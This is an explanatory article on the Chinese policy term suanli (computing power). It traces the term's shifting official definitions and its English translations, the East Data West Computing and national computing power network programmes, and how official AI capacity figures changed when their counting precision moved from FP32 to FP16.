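# Suanli (算力): "computing power" as a keyword of Chinese AI policy

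## What suanli means and how it became a policy word

Suanli (算力) is the Chinese word usually translated as "computing power" or "compute". In Chinese policy it means a resource that the state plans, builds, connects and counts, much like electricity. Ministries set national targets for it, cities write plans for it, and a government think tank ranks provinces by it. An official may use the word for only the processors in data centres, then a page later include the networks and storage around them. English versions use one word for both meanings, which tends to hide the shift.

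### The characters and the unit

算 (suàn) means "calculate". 力 (lì) means "force", "power" or "ability", and it ends many Chinese compounds, including 电力 (electric power), 劳动力 (labour power or the workforce) and 生产力 ("productive forces", a term from Marxist economics). To a Chinese reader, suanli therefore sounds like one more thing that an economy runs on. The English word "compute" doesn't have this association, and neither did an older Chinese technical term, 计算能力 ("computing ability"). Engineers used that term to rate supercomputers and processors, and it had no close tie to economics, according to *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a report on the "computing power economy". The report is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

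In cryptocurrency mining, 算力 means "hashrate". Miners compete by repeatedly running a hash function, a kind of digital fingerprinting. *Hash rate*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as the number of these functions a processor can calculate in a given time. The Chinese blockchain guide by yeasy measures 算力 in hashes per second, and one learners' dictionary, Mandarin Banana's *算力*, lists no other meaning. Another, p8nda's *算力*, says the word reached mainstream Chinese through mining in the 2010s, which is plausible, but it gives no evidence. Yeasy also equates Bitcoin's hashrate with 500 supercomputers by treating one hash as one floating-point operation. That conversion is unsuitable for policy because a modern Bitcoin mining chip can only hash, so it adds nothing to the totals that ministries publish.

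Those totals rest on a different unit. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP counts work done. FLOPS, with an S for "per second", is a rate, and measures what a machine can do. Chinese ministries mostly report EFLOPS, and 1 EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOPS. A machine that runs at 1 EFLOPS for a full day performs

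10^18 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP

and twice as many in two days, while its suanli stays at 1 EFLOPS throughout. English-speaking AI researchers use "compute" both for hardware and for the total operations in a training run. The official Chinese definitions that use FLOPS concern capacity alone, so nobody can work out from an EFLOPS figure how much training has taken place.

### From a list of facilities to a national target

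In March 2020 the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee called for faster construction of "new infrastructure" such as 5G networks and data centres, according to *构建以新型数据中心为核心的智能算力生态体系* (2021), a commentary by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) on its own data-centre policy. On 20 April 2020 the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), explained for the first time what the category contained: information infrastructure, older infrastructure with digital upgrades, and research facilities. The first group included "computing power infrastructure such as data centers and intelligent computing centers", in the translation on China Energy Portal's *NDRC clarifies the scope of “New Infrastructure” for the first time* (2020). An intelligent computing centre is a data centre with processors suited to AI. The NDRC did not define suanli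 there, and only gave facilities as examples.

On 14 July 2021, MIIT published a three-year plan for data centres that defined suanli and, for the first time, set a target in EFLOPS. Yang Jie (2021) reported in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展* that the ministry gave more weight to utilisation, computing power and energy efficiency, and less to size. Size had usually been measured in racks, the metal frames that hold the machines, but two racks can differ enormously in computing power. Huang Sheyu, in *加速建设算力网络 全面开启算力时代*, looked back on suanli as the hot word of 2021 and linked the industry's faster growth to the word's entry into state policy.

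The definition itself survives in a glossary on the Beijing city government's website, *名词解释* ("Explanation of terms"). That copy, from April 2022, does not name its parent document, but its origin is fairly certain. Its entry for a "new data centre" matches the ministry's July 2021 commentary word for word, and Yang quotes the same conversion of EFLOPS into laptops and supercomputers. A later study of green computing power, *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*, also traces another of its terms, 算效 (computing efficiency), to the notice that issued the three-year plan. So the glossary almost certainly dates from July 2021. In it MIIT defined 算力, with the English label "Computational Power, CP", as the ability of a data centre's servers to process data and output a result. The unit was FLOPS and the formula had two terms:

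CP = CP (general) + CP (high-performance)

CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, represented the first term, and GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, represented the second. The sum did not include networks or storage.

Two months later *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2021), a CAICT white paper that ranked the provinces, gave the word two senses. The narrow sense was close to the ministry's: the ability of a device to process data and produce a given result. The paper supported it with the economist William Nordhaus's definition of computing power as the amount of information a device can process per second. In the broad sense, the paper said, suanli was the new productive force of the digital economy. This sense concerned suanli's economic importance and did not cover more kinds of equipment. The paper counted three kinds of processing (basic, intelligent and supercomputing) under "scale"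 and put network bandwidth under the "environment" in which suanli develops.

### The 2023 Action Plan: one word, two scopes

In October 2023, MIIT and five other central bodies expanded the list of equipment that counts as suanli when they issued the *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, which runs to 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation the following month as *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The plan's opening sentence defines 算力 as a new type of productive force that combines information computing (信息计算力), network carrying (网络运载力) and data storage (数据存储力). Under this definition, suanli includes storage arrays and fibre links between cities.

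Anyone who turns to the glossary at the back to check will find no entry for 算力 on its own. The second entry is for 计算力, a different word by one character, and it contains the old server definition, the old unit and the old English label, "Computational Power, CP". Only the formula has changed much:

CP = CP (general) + CP (intelligent) + CP (super)

Between 2021 and 2023, MIIT moved its narrow definition from 算力 to 计算力 and made 算力 the broader term that includes it. CSET's translation uses "Computing Power (Compute)" both for 算力 in the opening sentence and as the heading of the 计算力 entry, so the English document has two conflicting definitions of compute.

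Chinese usage is also inconsistent. Under the heading 计算力, the ministries set their 2025 target for 算力规模 ("the scale of suanli") in EFLOPS, a unit that applies only to processors. But their glossary entry for 算力资源 (suanli resources) covers CPUs and GPUs as well as routers, storage arrays, firewalls, intrusion detection systems, and the building's power, water and cooling.

"Compute" therefore works as a translation of suanli in only some sentences of the plan. In the target line it loses nothing important, because the figure concerns processors and English readers take "compute" to mean processors. In the opening sentence, that reading would make them miss that the ministries include networks and storage in the term. In the entry on resources, calling a firewall a "compute resource" sounds odd.

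MIIT had supplied its own English translations of all three glossary terms, but CSET's translators replaced those for the other two components, noting each time that their own version was more accurate.

| Glossary term | MIIT's own English | CSET's English | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 计算力 | Computational Power | Computing Power (Compute) | Processing by data-centre servers, in FLOPS |
| 运载力 | Network Power | Carrying Capacity | Data transmission within and between data centres: bandwidth, delay, traffic management |
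| 存储力 | Storage Power | Storage Capacity | Volume of storage, its speed, security and energy use |

CSET's translations are better English than MIIT's, whose "network power" suggests influence and "storage power" a battery, but they lose a pattern in the Chinese. There, three words ending in 力 add up to a fourth, 算力, which the ministries then call a kind of 生产力, so the sentence sounds almost like a derivation. English readers can't see this pattern when the terms are translated as one "power", two "capacities" and a "force". MIIT's labels are clumsy, but they preserve the first part of it, in which three kinds of "power" make up a fourth.

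The broad definition has lasted. The Standardization Administration of China's *Intelligent computing* (2025), a national terminology standard issued in October, defines computing power as the ability to process information comprehensively and lists computing, storage and network carrying as its parts. A standards seller's rough English draft translates the note under that definition as "Computing power includes computing power", using the same phrase for the whole and for one of its parts.

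The words around 算力 are a better guide to its meaning in a given sentence than the document's own definition. With a figure in FLOPS, it has the narrow sense of processors only. It also has that sense in a list with 运力 and 存力, the short forms for carrying and storage, because the writer has named the other parts separately. Words such as "resources", "infrastructure" or "centre" after 算力 usually indicate the broad sense. For texts from before October 2023, the narrow sense is the safer starting assumption.

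Two later plans show how this works. Shenzhen's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, a local version of the national plan, repeats the formal trio 计算力, 运载力 and 存储力 in its overall goal. A few lines later it calls for diverse 算力, secure 存力 and well-connected 运力, then sets suanli targets in EFLOPS. Both signs there point to the narrow sense, despite the national definition. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划*, a 2025 plan for linking up computing facilities, is harder to interpret. It aims to make computing, storage and network services (算、存、网) work together so that supply and demand for 算力 can meet across owners and regions. Since the plan aims to connect all three services, the broad sense fits better, though a translator could defend the narrow one.

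### A productive force, in three versions

In Marxist theory, a society's productive forces are its workers and their skills, their tools, and the materials they work on. The relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and control under which people use them. By calling suanli a productive force (生产力), the ministries are placing it among the basic means by which a country produces wealth, though in everyday Chinese the word can also mean "productivity", or output per worker. The term also carries political approval, because Chinese leaders have long treated the growth of productive forces as a central task. Deng Xiaoping called science and technology the "primary productive force" in 1988.

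CAICT has tried to ground the term in Marxist theory, without much rigour. In its 2021 white paper, it called data the new means of production, suanli the new productive force and algorithms the new relations of production. But in Marx, the means of production are already part of the productive forces, and relations of production are social relations such as ownership, not algorithms. In a 2025 report, CAICT used the textbook elements of the productive forces instead, classing computing infrastructure as the means of labour, alongside the industry's workers and the digital information they work on. This makes the infrastructure only one element of a productive force, although CAICT calls suanli itself the productive force in the report's first line.

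Three Chinese phrases that differ only in the adjective before 生产力 ("productive force") look nearly alike in English. CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021) uses 新的生产力, "a new productive force". The 2023 plan uses 新型生产力, "a new-type productive force". CSET's translators rendered both as "a new productive force". The third phrase, 新质生产力, "new quality productive forces", is the slogan Xi Jinping introduced in September 2023 for growth led by advanced technology. A reader who knows the slogan from the news could easily mistake either of the other phrases for it.

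Neither the 2021 paper nor the October 2023 plan refers to Xi's slogan, 新质生产力 (new quality productive forces). The paper predates the slogan by two years, and the plan's phrase, 新型生产力 (new type of productive forces), was in use before Xi spoke. KPMG (2023), the accounting firm, applied it to suanli in a Chinese report that July. Official writers had connected suanli with the slogan by 2025. An English text from the Digital China Summit (2025), published in August, describes the growth of the computing industry as laying a foundation for new quality productive forces, which treats the two as separate. A month later CAICT called suanli itself the 新质生产力 of the digital and intelligent age. Earlier examples may well exist.

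Perhaps little should be read into such a sentence, since the formula is older than the policies it now introduces and many people have used it. In November 2020 Shan Zhiguang, an official at the State Information Center, a government research body, called 计算力 the "core productive force" of the intelligent age. Huanqiu's *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》正式发布* (2020) reports that he was speaking at the launch of a guide to building intelligent computing centres. His department had produced the guide with Inspur, a company that makes servers. CAICT put its own version of the formula in the first lines of the 2021 white paper, and its *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2022) repeats the clause almost character for character. Writers can change the adjective as the leadership's vocabulary changes, so they are probably not reporting a new finding about computers.

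There is also some evidence that the language guides investment. CAICT attributes rising investment both to the state's high regard for suanli as a new quality productive force and to demand from large AI models. Its examples include China Mobile, which spent 37.1 billion yuan on its computing power network in 2024, and Alibaba, which announced 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Tencent's capital spending rose by 221 per cent in 2024, to 76.7 billion yuan. These figures cannot separate the effects of the two causes, and American technology companies also raised their spending steeply in the same period without a doctrine of productive forces.

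The opening formula is good evidence that suanli has official favour, but planning rules with numbers and conditions are better evidence of what the state will fund or permit. In July 2024 the Chinese government required regions with national computing hubs to take more than 60 per cent of the country's new suanli by the end of 2025. It also told cities whose existing data centres stood more than half empty not to plan large new ones, as a general principle. In the same passage, it also called for strengthening the 生产力布局 of AI, literally the "layout of productive forces", an old planners' term for deciding where major industrial capacity goes. The term places data centres among the things whose location the state expects to decide. But builders have to comply with the percentage and occupancy rules, which would be just as binding without the Marxist vocabulary.

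### Choosing the English word

A bad translation of suanli can hide the fact that a text is about computing power. CnTechPost's *China issues three-year action plan for new data center development* (2021) calls the national computing power network China was building a "national integrated arithmetic network". A machine-made summary of MIIT's *工业和信息化部关于印发《算力互联互通行动计划》的通知* (2025) translates the name of a plan for interconnected computing power as the "Powerful Internet Interconnection Action Plan".

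Competent translators vary too. State media prefer "computing power", as in China Daily's *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划 action plan for the high-quality development of computing power infrastructure* (2023). CSET has "computing power" in the title of the 2023 plan and mostly "compute" in the text. In GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a single passage has "computing power", "computing resources" and a "compute partnership". Some variation is right. Ben Murphy, who edited CSET's translation of the plan, argues in Murphy's *Translating Qiangguo into English* that many Chinese words need different English in different uses; his example is 安全, which can be "safety" or "security". For suanli the choice can follow the sense:

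- Use "computing power" by default, in the names of programmes and wherever the writer includes networks and storage. In that broad sense, say so at the first mention: "computing power (算力), here including networks and storage".
- Use "computing capacity" for an amount in FLOPS, and for 计算力 where it stands beside 运载力 and 存储力. "Computing capacity, carrying capacity and storage capacity" also gives back in English some of the repetition that 力 provides in Chinese.
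- Keep "compute" for English-language debates about AI hardware and for quotations from published translations.
- Use "hashrate" only for cryptocurrency mining, where the unit is hashes per second.

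## How to read the computing power network programmes

Two national programmes are built around suanli, and Chinese documents often mention them together. East Data West Computing (东数西算) mainly concerns where data centres are located. The national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网) aims to link them, so that a customer in one city can use idle machines in another. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for both in one sentence, according to People's Daily's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026).

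### East Data West Computing

Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*, traces the project to Guizhou, a poor inland province that began trying to attract data centres in the early 2010s with its cool climate and hydropower. The project became national policy in May 2021, when the NDRC and three other central agencies issued the *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, an implementation plan for computing hubs. The plan's title doesn't contain the project's name, 东数西算, so the document number, 发改高技〔2021〕709号, is the safer way to recognise it in a footnote. Liu Jiamin (2021) gives the number in a Japanese briefing for Mizuho.

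The agencies reasoned that the big eastern cities have the users, but that large data centres there compete for land, water and electricity. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have renewable energy and suitable climates. The plan made those four places national hubs, along with four regions of high demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao and Chengdu-Chongqing. On 17 February 2022 the government launched the project with these eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters inside them, as Hanso (2025) recounts in *More Than Meets the AI*.

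The plan sorts jobs by how much delay they can tolerate:

| Where the machines are | One-way delay limit | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside cities | 10 milliseconds | High-frequency trading, virtual reality, connected vehicles |
| Clusters in general | 20 milliseconds | Telemedicine, video calls, AI inference (running a finished model to answer requests) |
| Clusters in the four western and northern hubs, as a priority | 20 milliseconds, though these jobs hardly need it | Background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup |

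Model training isn't on the 2021 list. An official of the National Data Administration (NDA), the government's data agency, added it in a 2024 interview, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, together with video rendering. Training suits a remote site because a run can last for weeks and nobody is waiting for each step. The training data still has to get there, however. Sending 100 terabytes over a line of one gigabit per second takes

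8 × 10^14 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 9 days

and Hanso puts the rent of such a line at about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three quarters of the total cost of a job. Partly for that reason, many western centres have ended up storing data instead of processing it, and Chinese analysts now joke about 东数西存, "east data, west storage".

The NDA official also listed inference among the jobs that can go west, whereas the 2021 plan had classed it as real-time work. Both can be right, because inference includes batch jobs, such as labelling a million photographs overnight, as well as real-time ones, such as answering a chatbot user. A promise to move 推理 (inference) west could refer to either kind, so readers need to check which.

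Much eastern data never leaves the east, although the project's name suggests that it moves west. When data does move, the results come back. The NDA official described 东数东算 and 西数西算 (computing eastern data in the east and western data in the west) as complements to the project, for jobs such as self-driving cars and securities trading. Chengdu and Chongqing are in the west, but the plan treats them like the coastal hubs. At the end of June 2026, the east still had 55.9 per cent of China's AI computing capacity and the west had 32.6 per cent, according to Guo Jin (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*.

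The 2021 plan imposes modest commitments. Its delay limits and its rule of one or two clusters per hub apply 原则上 ("in principle"), which leaves room for exceptions. Local governments had to draw up hub plans, and the central agencies offered qualifying projects help with energy quotas. In December 2023 the government set a much firmer target, which it repeated in July 2024, for hub regions to have more than 60 per cent of new capacity.

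### The national integrated computing power network

In December 2023 five central bodies issued a document (发改数据〔2023〕1779号) whose title joins the two programmes. It is a set of 实施意见, literally "implementation opinions", but 意见 in a title like this means policy instructions. Official English versions, such as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), use "implementation plan". That is also the usual English for the 2021 document, so a citation needs the year or document number.

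The NDA defines the network as digital infrastructure for dispatching and operating computing resources of all kinds across the country. MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan describes most of the machinery, which works in four steps:

1. **Connect.** Telecom operators link the sites with fast lines, and the sites adopt common interfaces and transfer protocols.
2. **Register and monitor.** Each pool of capacity receives a standard identifier that encodes its owner, industry, location, type and specification. Platforms use it to look up what exists and how busy it is.
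3. **Match.** A customer describes a job, and a platform looks for suitable free capacity and a network path to it. Software then moves the job there.
4. **Bill.** The seller charges by use, for example in card-hours (one AI processor for one hour), under common rules for measuring, pricing and trading.

MIIT has set deadlines of 2026 for the standards and for linking the leading companies, and 2028 for basic nationwide interconnection. The deadlines apply to "public computing power" (公共算力), in which the ministry includes capacity from companies. Gong (2025) explains in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* that the aim is to make computing power easier to access, whoever provides it. "Public" here probably means open to outside customers, as in "public cloud", though an English reader could take it to mean state-owned.

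The second step is the furthest along, though the published figures seem to disagree. In July 2026 Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026) reported that the network's monitoring and dispatch platform had connected about 70 per cent of the country's intelligent computing resources. In September People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) gave "over 60 per cent" of all computing power. Coverage needn't have fallen, because the second figure has a larger base. Guo Jin puts AI capacity at 95.1 per cent of the national total in June, so 70 per cent of it would be

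0.70 × 0.951 ≈ 0.67

or about 67 per cent of everything, even if the platform covered no other machines at all. This assumes that both reports weight capacity by FLOPS, which neither states.

A third announcement, also from September, concerns a different system, the China Computing Power Platform (中国算力平台), which MIIT guides. According to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), an article from an industry newspaper, the platform had ten provincial-level regions connected in August 2025 and has since been extending to all 31 on the mainland. The article announces nationwide monitoring but doesn't say that every region has joined, and a link to a province wouldn't mean a link to every data centre in it. It also declares a new stage of "full-chain dispatch" (全链调度), but its last paragraph lists putting integrated dispatch into practice as a next step.

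### Names that look alike

| Chinese | English | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 全国一体化算力网 | national integrated computing power network | The state's planned system for linking, monitoring and selling capacity |
| 算力网络 | computing power network, with the Chinese beside it | The telecom operators' technical concept; in older state documents, also the hub system |
| 算力互联网 | computing power internet | MIIT's goal for 2028, once public capacity is interconnected |
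| 中国算力平台 | China Computing Power Platform | A monitoring system and online marketplace under MIIT's guidance |

The operators' 算力网络 came before the state's 算力网. China Telecom defined the term in a white paper in November 2020, and China Mobile published its own a year later, as Huang recounts. The operators use the term for a telecom network that includes computing in the service, so that a customer buys processing and transmission together. That idea can apply inside a single company, whereas the state's 算力网 has to work across many.

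The prefix 全国一体化 ("national integrated") is a better clue to the state programme than the final character, which is unreliable because the 2021 plan calls its hubs 全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点. That name contains 算力网络 and is still in use.

In English, "computing power network" covers both. Li (2024), in *Plan to Accelerate National Computing Power Network Development*, uses the long but exact "national integrated computing power network". China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) uses "grid". "Grid" conveys the comparison with electricity, but it is confusing in any text that also mentions power-grid companies, and "grid computing" already means pooling scattered computers.

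### Words borrowed from utilities and subsidies

Chinese grid operators use 调度 to mean deciding which power stations run. In computing, it means assigning jobs to machines. Engineers call this "scheduling" in English, as does Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). "Dispatch" keeps the connection to the power grid. Officials also use 调度 for keeping construction projects on track. The 协调调度机制会 that the NDRC held in August 2026, for example, was about coordinating major projects, so "dispatch" would be a mistranslation there.

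算电协同, "computing-electricity coordination", means that computing adjusts to the power supply and the power supply adjusts to computing. Liu Liehong, who heads the NDA, defines it as a deep integration of computing facilities with the power system that matches resources as conditions change. At a data-centre park in Huailai, north-west of Beijing, operators take on more computing jobs when wind and solar power are plentiful, and use energy storage to adjust when output varies. In Zhongwei, in Ningxia, a solar farm supplies a computing park through four dedicated lines, which a China Mobile manager estimates saves 100 million yuan a year compared with the east coast. Official reports present both as examples of coordination, but Zhongwei looks more like buying cheap power nearby, which Xinhua's own reporters say is not enough. Coordination matters because China's computing centres use a lot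 of electricity, 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025.

Local governments issue 算力券 ("computing power vouchers") to reduce customers' bills, so the term refers to a subsidy rather than rationing. In Yichang, Hubei, a centre for one-person companies helps founders apply for them. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) recommends vouchers over payments to the builders of computing centres, because customers would then decide which centres deserve the money. A 算力超市 ("computing power supermarket") is an online catalogue. A 算力银行 ("computing power bank") pools capacity, but users cannot deposit processing time and withdraw it later.

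### The programme in 2026

In April 2026 the Politburo called for stronger planning and construction of "six networks" (六张网). Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) lists them as water, power grids, computing power, telecommunications, underground urban pipelines and logistics. Since the Politburo's call, 算力网 has often appeared without its prefix, listed alongside water and power.

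Officials now summarise the layout as "8+10+3", for the eight hubs and ten clusters that date from 2022 and three new zones for computing-electricity coordination. In August an NDRC meeting discussed a "2+3+N" mechanism, which would bring together two power-grid companies, three telecom operators and any number of computing companies. Yicai's report (2026) uses the verb 研究建立, "study and establish", so it is weak evidence that the mechanism was already running. In October Xinhua reported that new central guidelines on new quality productive forces included building the network.

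Another circulating figure, 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment by 2030, comes from Guo Mingjun, an official at the State Information Center. He did not present it as a budget, so it is best read as a forecast.

The NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network while the commission coordinated and guided, according to *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (2026), from Science and Technology Daily. More than 20 separate dispatch organisations have joined the national platform, which still has "trial and verification" (试验验证) in its name. This is a looser arrangement than the one giant state computer that some English coverage suggests. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that Beijing wanted a national, state-run cloud service to sell surplus capacity, and TechRadar quoted a CAICT engineer, Chen Yili, as saying that "everything will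 be handed over to our cloud".

The "market" here includes state-owned companies. The three big telecom operators, all state-owned, hold 28 per cent of it by Guo Jin's account. The state also keeps strong control over location and approvals. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes an NDRC review that tightened checks on new projects and banned small local ones, after more than 100 cancellations in 18 months.

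Local plans also set their own targets. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) aims for 100,000 P of dispatchable (可调度) AI capacity by 2027. It also brings in computing power from Xinjiang, so the target may well include machines in another region, and adding up local targets could count those machines twice.

### How far the comparison with electricity holds

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, says that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity. The two are similar in some respects, since supply and demand are in different places, demand has peaks, and a producer with spare capacity can sell it over a network. In China Daily, Gao says he expects the next five years to be spent coordinating computing jobs within companies or between partners, and that seamless use across providers could take one or two decades.

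The most important difference between a power grid and a computing power network is that electricity is interchangeable and computing power isn't. A kettle works the same whether its electricity comes from a dam or a wind farm. But software written for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA platform needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a platform called CANN, so a centre can have working chips that customers' existing software can't use. Guo Jin reports that linking unlike chips in one job also makes them much less efficient, and that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips are almost fully booked while most of those with lesser brands stand idle.

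Delay is a second limit, partly for physical reasons. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so a service that must reach Shanghai within 5 milliseconds has to be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out all four western and northern hubs. The 20-millisecond target is physically easier to meet. Li Chao said that by the end of 2025 the delay from every province to the eight hubs was below 20 milliseconds, but Guo Jin still reports 100 milliseconds from some unnamed places to Shanghai. The two claims are compatible, because the NDRC's figure covers only transmission to the hubs, while a customer also waits for local networks and for the machines.

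Idle capacity predates the network. In 2022 Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center told China Securities Journal that reducing vacancy in central and western data centres was one of the starting points of East Data West Computing. The figure now cited is that China uses only 36.8 per cent of its AI computing power. According to Huxiu's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026), a repost from a WeChat account, the figure comes from CAICT and covers 2025, when AI computing centres had about 3.8 billion card-hours available and customers used 1.4 billion.

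The repost takes this to confirm another estimate, an average utilisation of 30 per cent from a Tencent Cloud manager, and concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing is wasted. But the manager's figure is the product of how efficiently the chips run (0.6) and how fully loaded they are (0.5), and only the second factor measures idleness. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) counts at least five measures that people call utilisation, from filled racks to paying customers. Guo Jin's comparison of 36.8 per cent in China with a vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North America mixes two of them, since a fully let data centre can still have idle chips.

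Economic Daily describes a shortage of computing power alongside the idle machines, with one leading AI company suspending new subscriptions because it was close to its limit, so the low use does not show that China has too much computing power. The idle machines are mostly in smaller centres and local state-owned platforms, which often have weak software support or no clear customers. Low use also does not prove that moving computing west has failed. Dong Zhu, Dong Siying and Ma Pengfei (2026) found that East Data West Computing raised listed companies' use of data. They measured this partly from the wording of annual reports, and their data end in 2023, so the result is little evidence about the AI centres built since.

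Power stations also stand idle part of the time, but a grid has meters and settled rules for who pays whom. Economic Daily notes that dispatch between different owners of computing power still lacks trusted metering and settlement. Li Chao gave a similar list of bottlenecks for the NDRC in June 2026, including planning and pricing between the computing and power networks, weak integration with telecommunications, and the technology and rules for monitoring and dispatch. Zhang Huawei, who manages a dispatch platform at China Mobile, told People's Daily that it is still undecided how dispatch should work, whether one body should run it, and how to divide the proceeds.

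## How to read the capacity figures

Two official figures for China's AI computing power can differ by a factor of about eight for the same machines, because the government changed the numerical precision in which it counts. Before using a figure, a reader needs to know its unit, the category of capacity, the precision, the date, and whether the machines are planned, built or working. The precision matters most, but news reports often leave it out.

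### Unit, category, date and status

In June 2026 Li Chao of the NDRC said that China had built 188.2万P of intelligent computing power by the end of March. 万 means 10,000 and P means 10^15 FLOPS, so

188.2 × 10^4 × 10^15 FLOPS = 1.882 × 10^21 FLOPS = 1,882 EFLOPS

As a shortcut, 1万P is 10 EFLOPS.

Chinese newspapers usually explain EFLOPS as 百亿亿次 operations a second. 亿 is 10^8, so 百亿亿 is 100 × 10^8 × 10^8, or 10^18. It is easy to drop one 亿, as New Express's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS 同比增长177％* (2026) does when it explains 2,185 EFLOPS as 2,185 百亿次. That figure is a hundred million times too small, roughly the speed of one gaming graphics card.

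Li's figure covers only 智能算力, intelligent computing power. A figure for 算力规模 or 算力总规模 ("total scale") normally also includes ordinary servers and supercomputers. The date matters because the intelligent computing figure has been more than doubling every year.

The verb used with a capacity figure usually indicates its status. 规划 means planned, 建成 means built, and 投运 means put into operation. CAICT reports that one data centre in Pinghu, a small city near Shanghai, has 4.9万 PFLOPS (49 EFLOPS), of which 4.6万 (46 EFLOPS) is in operation. Neither figure measures how heavily the machines are used. 在用 ("in use") can mislead because in rack counts it usually means that the data centre has opened, whether or not it has customers.

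### The 2025 target and the change of precision

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. FP16 numbers have half as many bits as FP32 numbers, but switching to them often more than doubles the speed, because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying tables of short numbers. The gain varies by chip, so no single factor converts FP32 figures into FP16 figures. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 67 teraFLOPS (10^12 FLOPS) in FP32 and about 989 in FP16, about 15 times as much. It rates the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China, at 44 and 148, about 3.4 times as much.

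This causes trouble with the best-known Chinese target. In the 2023 plan, MIIT and its partners aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS in total by 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent:

0.35 × 300 = 105 EFLOPS

In August 2025 a vice-minister announced that China had 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power as of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). China seemed to have reached more than seven times its target six months before the deadline.

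The plan doesn't specify a precision, but its figures are almost certainly in FP32. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) quotes the ministry's total for the end of 2023 as 230 EFLOPS in FP32, and the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 EFLOPS in FP32 a year later. The plan's interim targets for those years were 220 and 260 EFLOPS, so the targets and totals look like the same series. The plan's glossary also equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each Tianhe-2A peaks at about 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64 and twice that in FP32, so five of them reach 1 EFLOPS only in FP32.

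The 788 is in FP16. Huanqiu doesn't say so, but Zhou Yuan and Tang Shining (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, report 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16 for June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, and

2,185 ÷ 2.77 ≈ 789

Growth alone cannot explain the gap between the two series. In the older series, intelligent computing power passed 76 EFLOPS in June 2024, as Liu Yuying (2024) reported in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, and reached 90 EFLOPS by December. For March 2025, CAICT gives 748 EFLOPS in FP16, about eight times the December figure, and a country's AI hardware does not grow that much in three months.

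Real growth can be roughly separated from the change of measure. The older series grew by about 9 per cent a quarter in late 2024. At that rate, it would have reached 98 EFLOPS in March 2025, so the change of measure accounts for a factor of 748 ÷ 98 ≈ 7.6. At 5 per cent, the growth rate of the following quarter, the factor is 7.9. Dividing by these factors puts June 2025 at 100 to 104 EFLOPS on the old measure, almost exactly on target. The published figure for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, becomes about 200 to 210. China therefore probably overshot its AI target by a factor of two, rather than the factor of fifteen implied by the raw numbers.

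An outside estimate gives some support. According to Gu Yekai (2025), the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing power at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, 8.1 times the official figure of 90. However, IDC uses a different method, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

The factor may also reflect more than precision. CAICT says that traditional government statistics long had an unclear baseline (底数不明), and credits the China Computing Power Platform with a fuller register. Some of the jump could therefore come from existing machines that officials had missed. The mix of chips has also changed since early 2025, which makes the conversion for December less reliable than the one for June.

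| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 76 | FP32, inferred |
| December 2024 | 90 | FP32, inferred |
| March 2025 | 748 | FP16 |
| June 2025 | 788 | FP16, inferred |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | FP16, inferred |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | FP16 |

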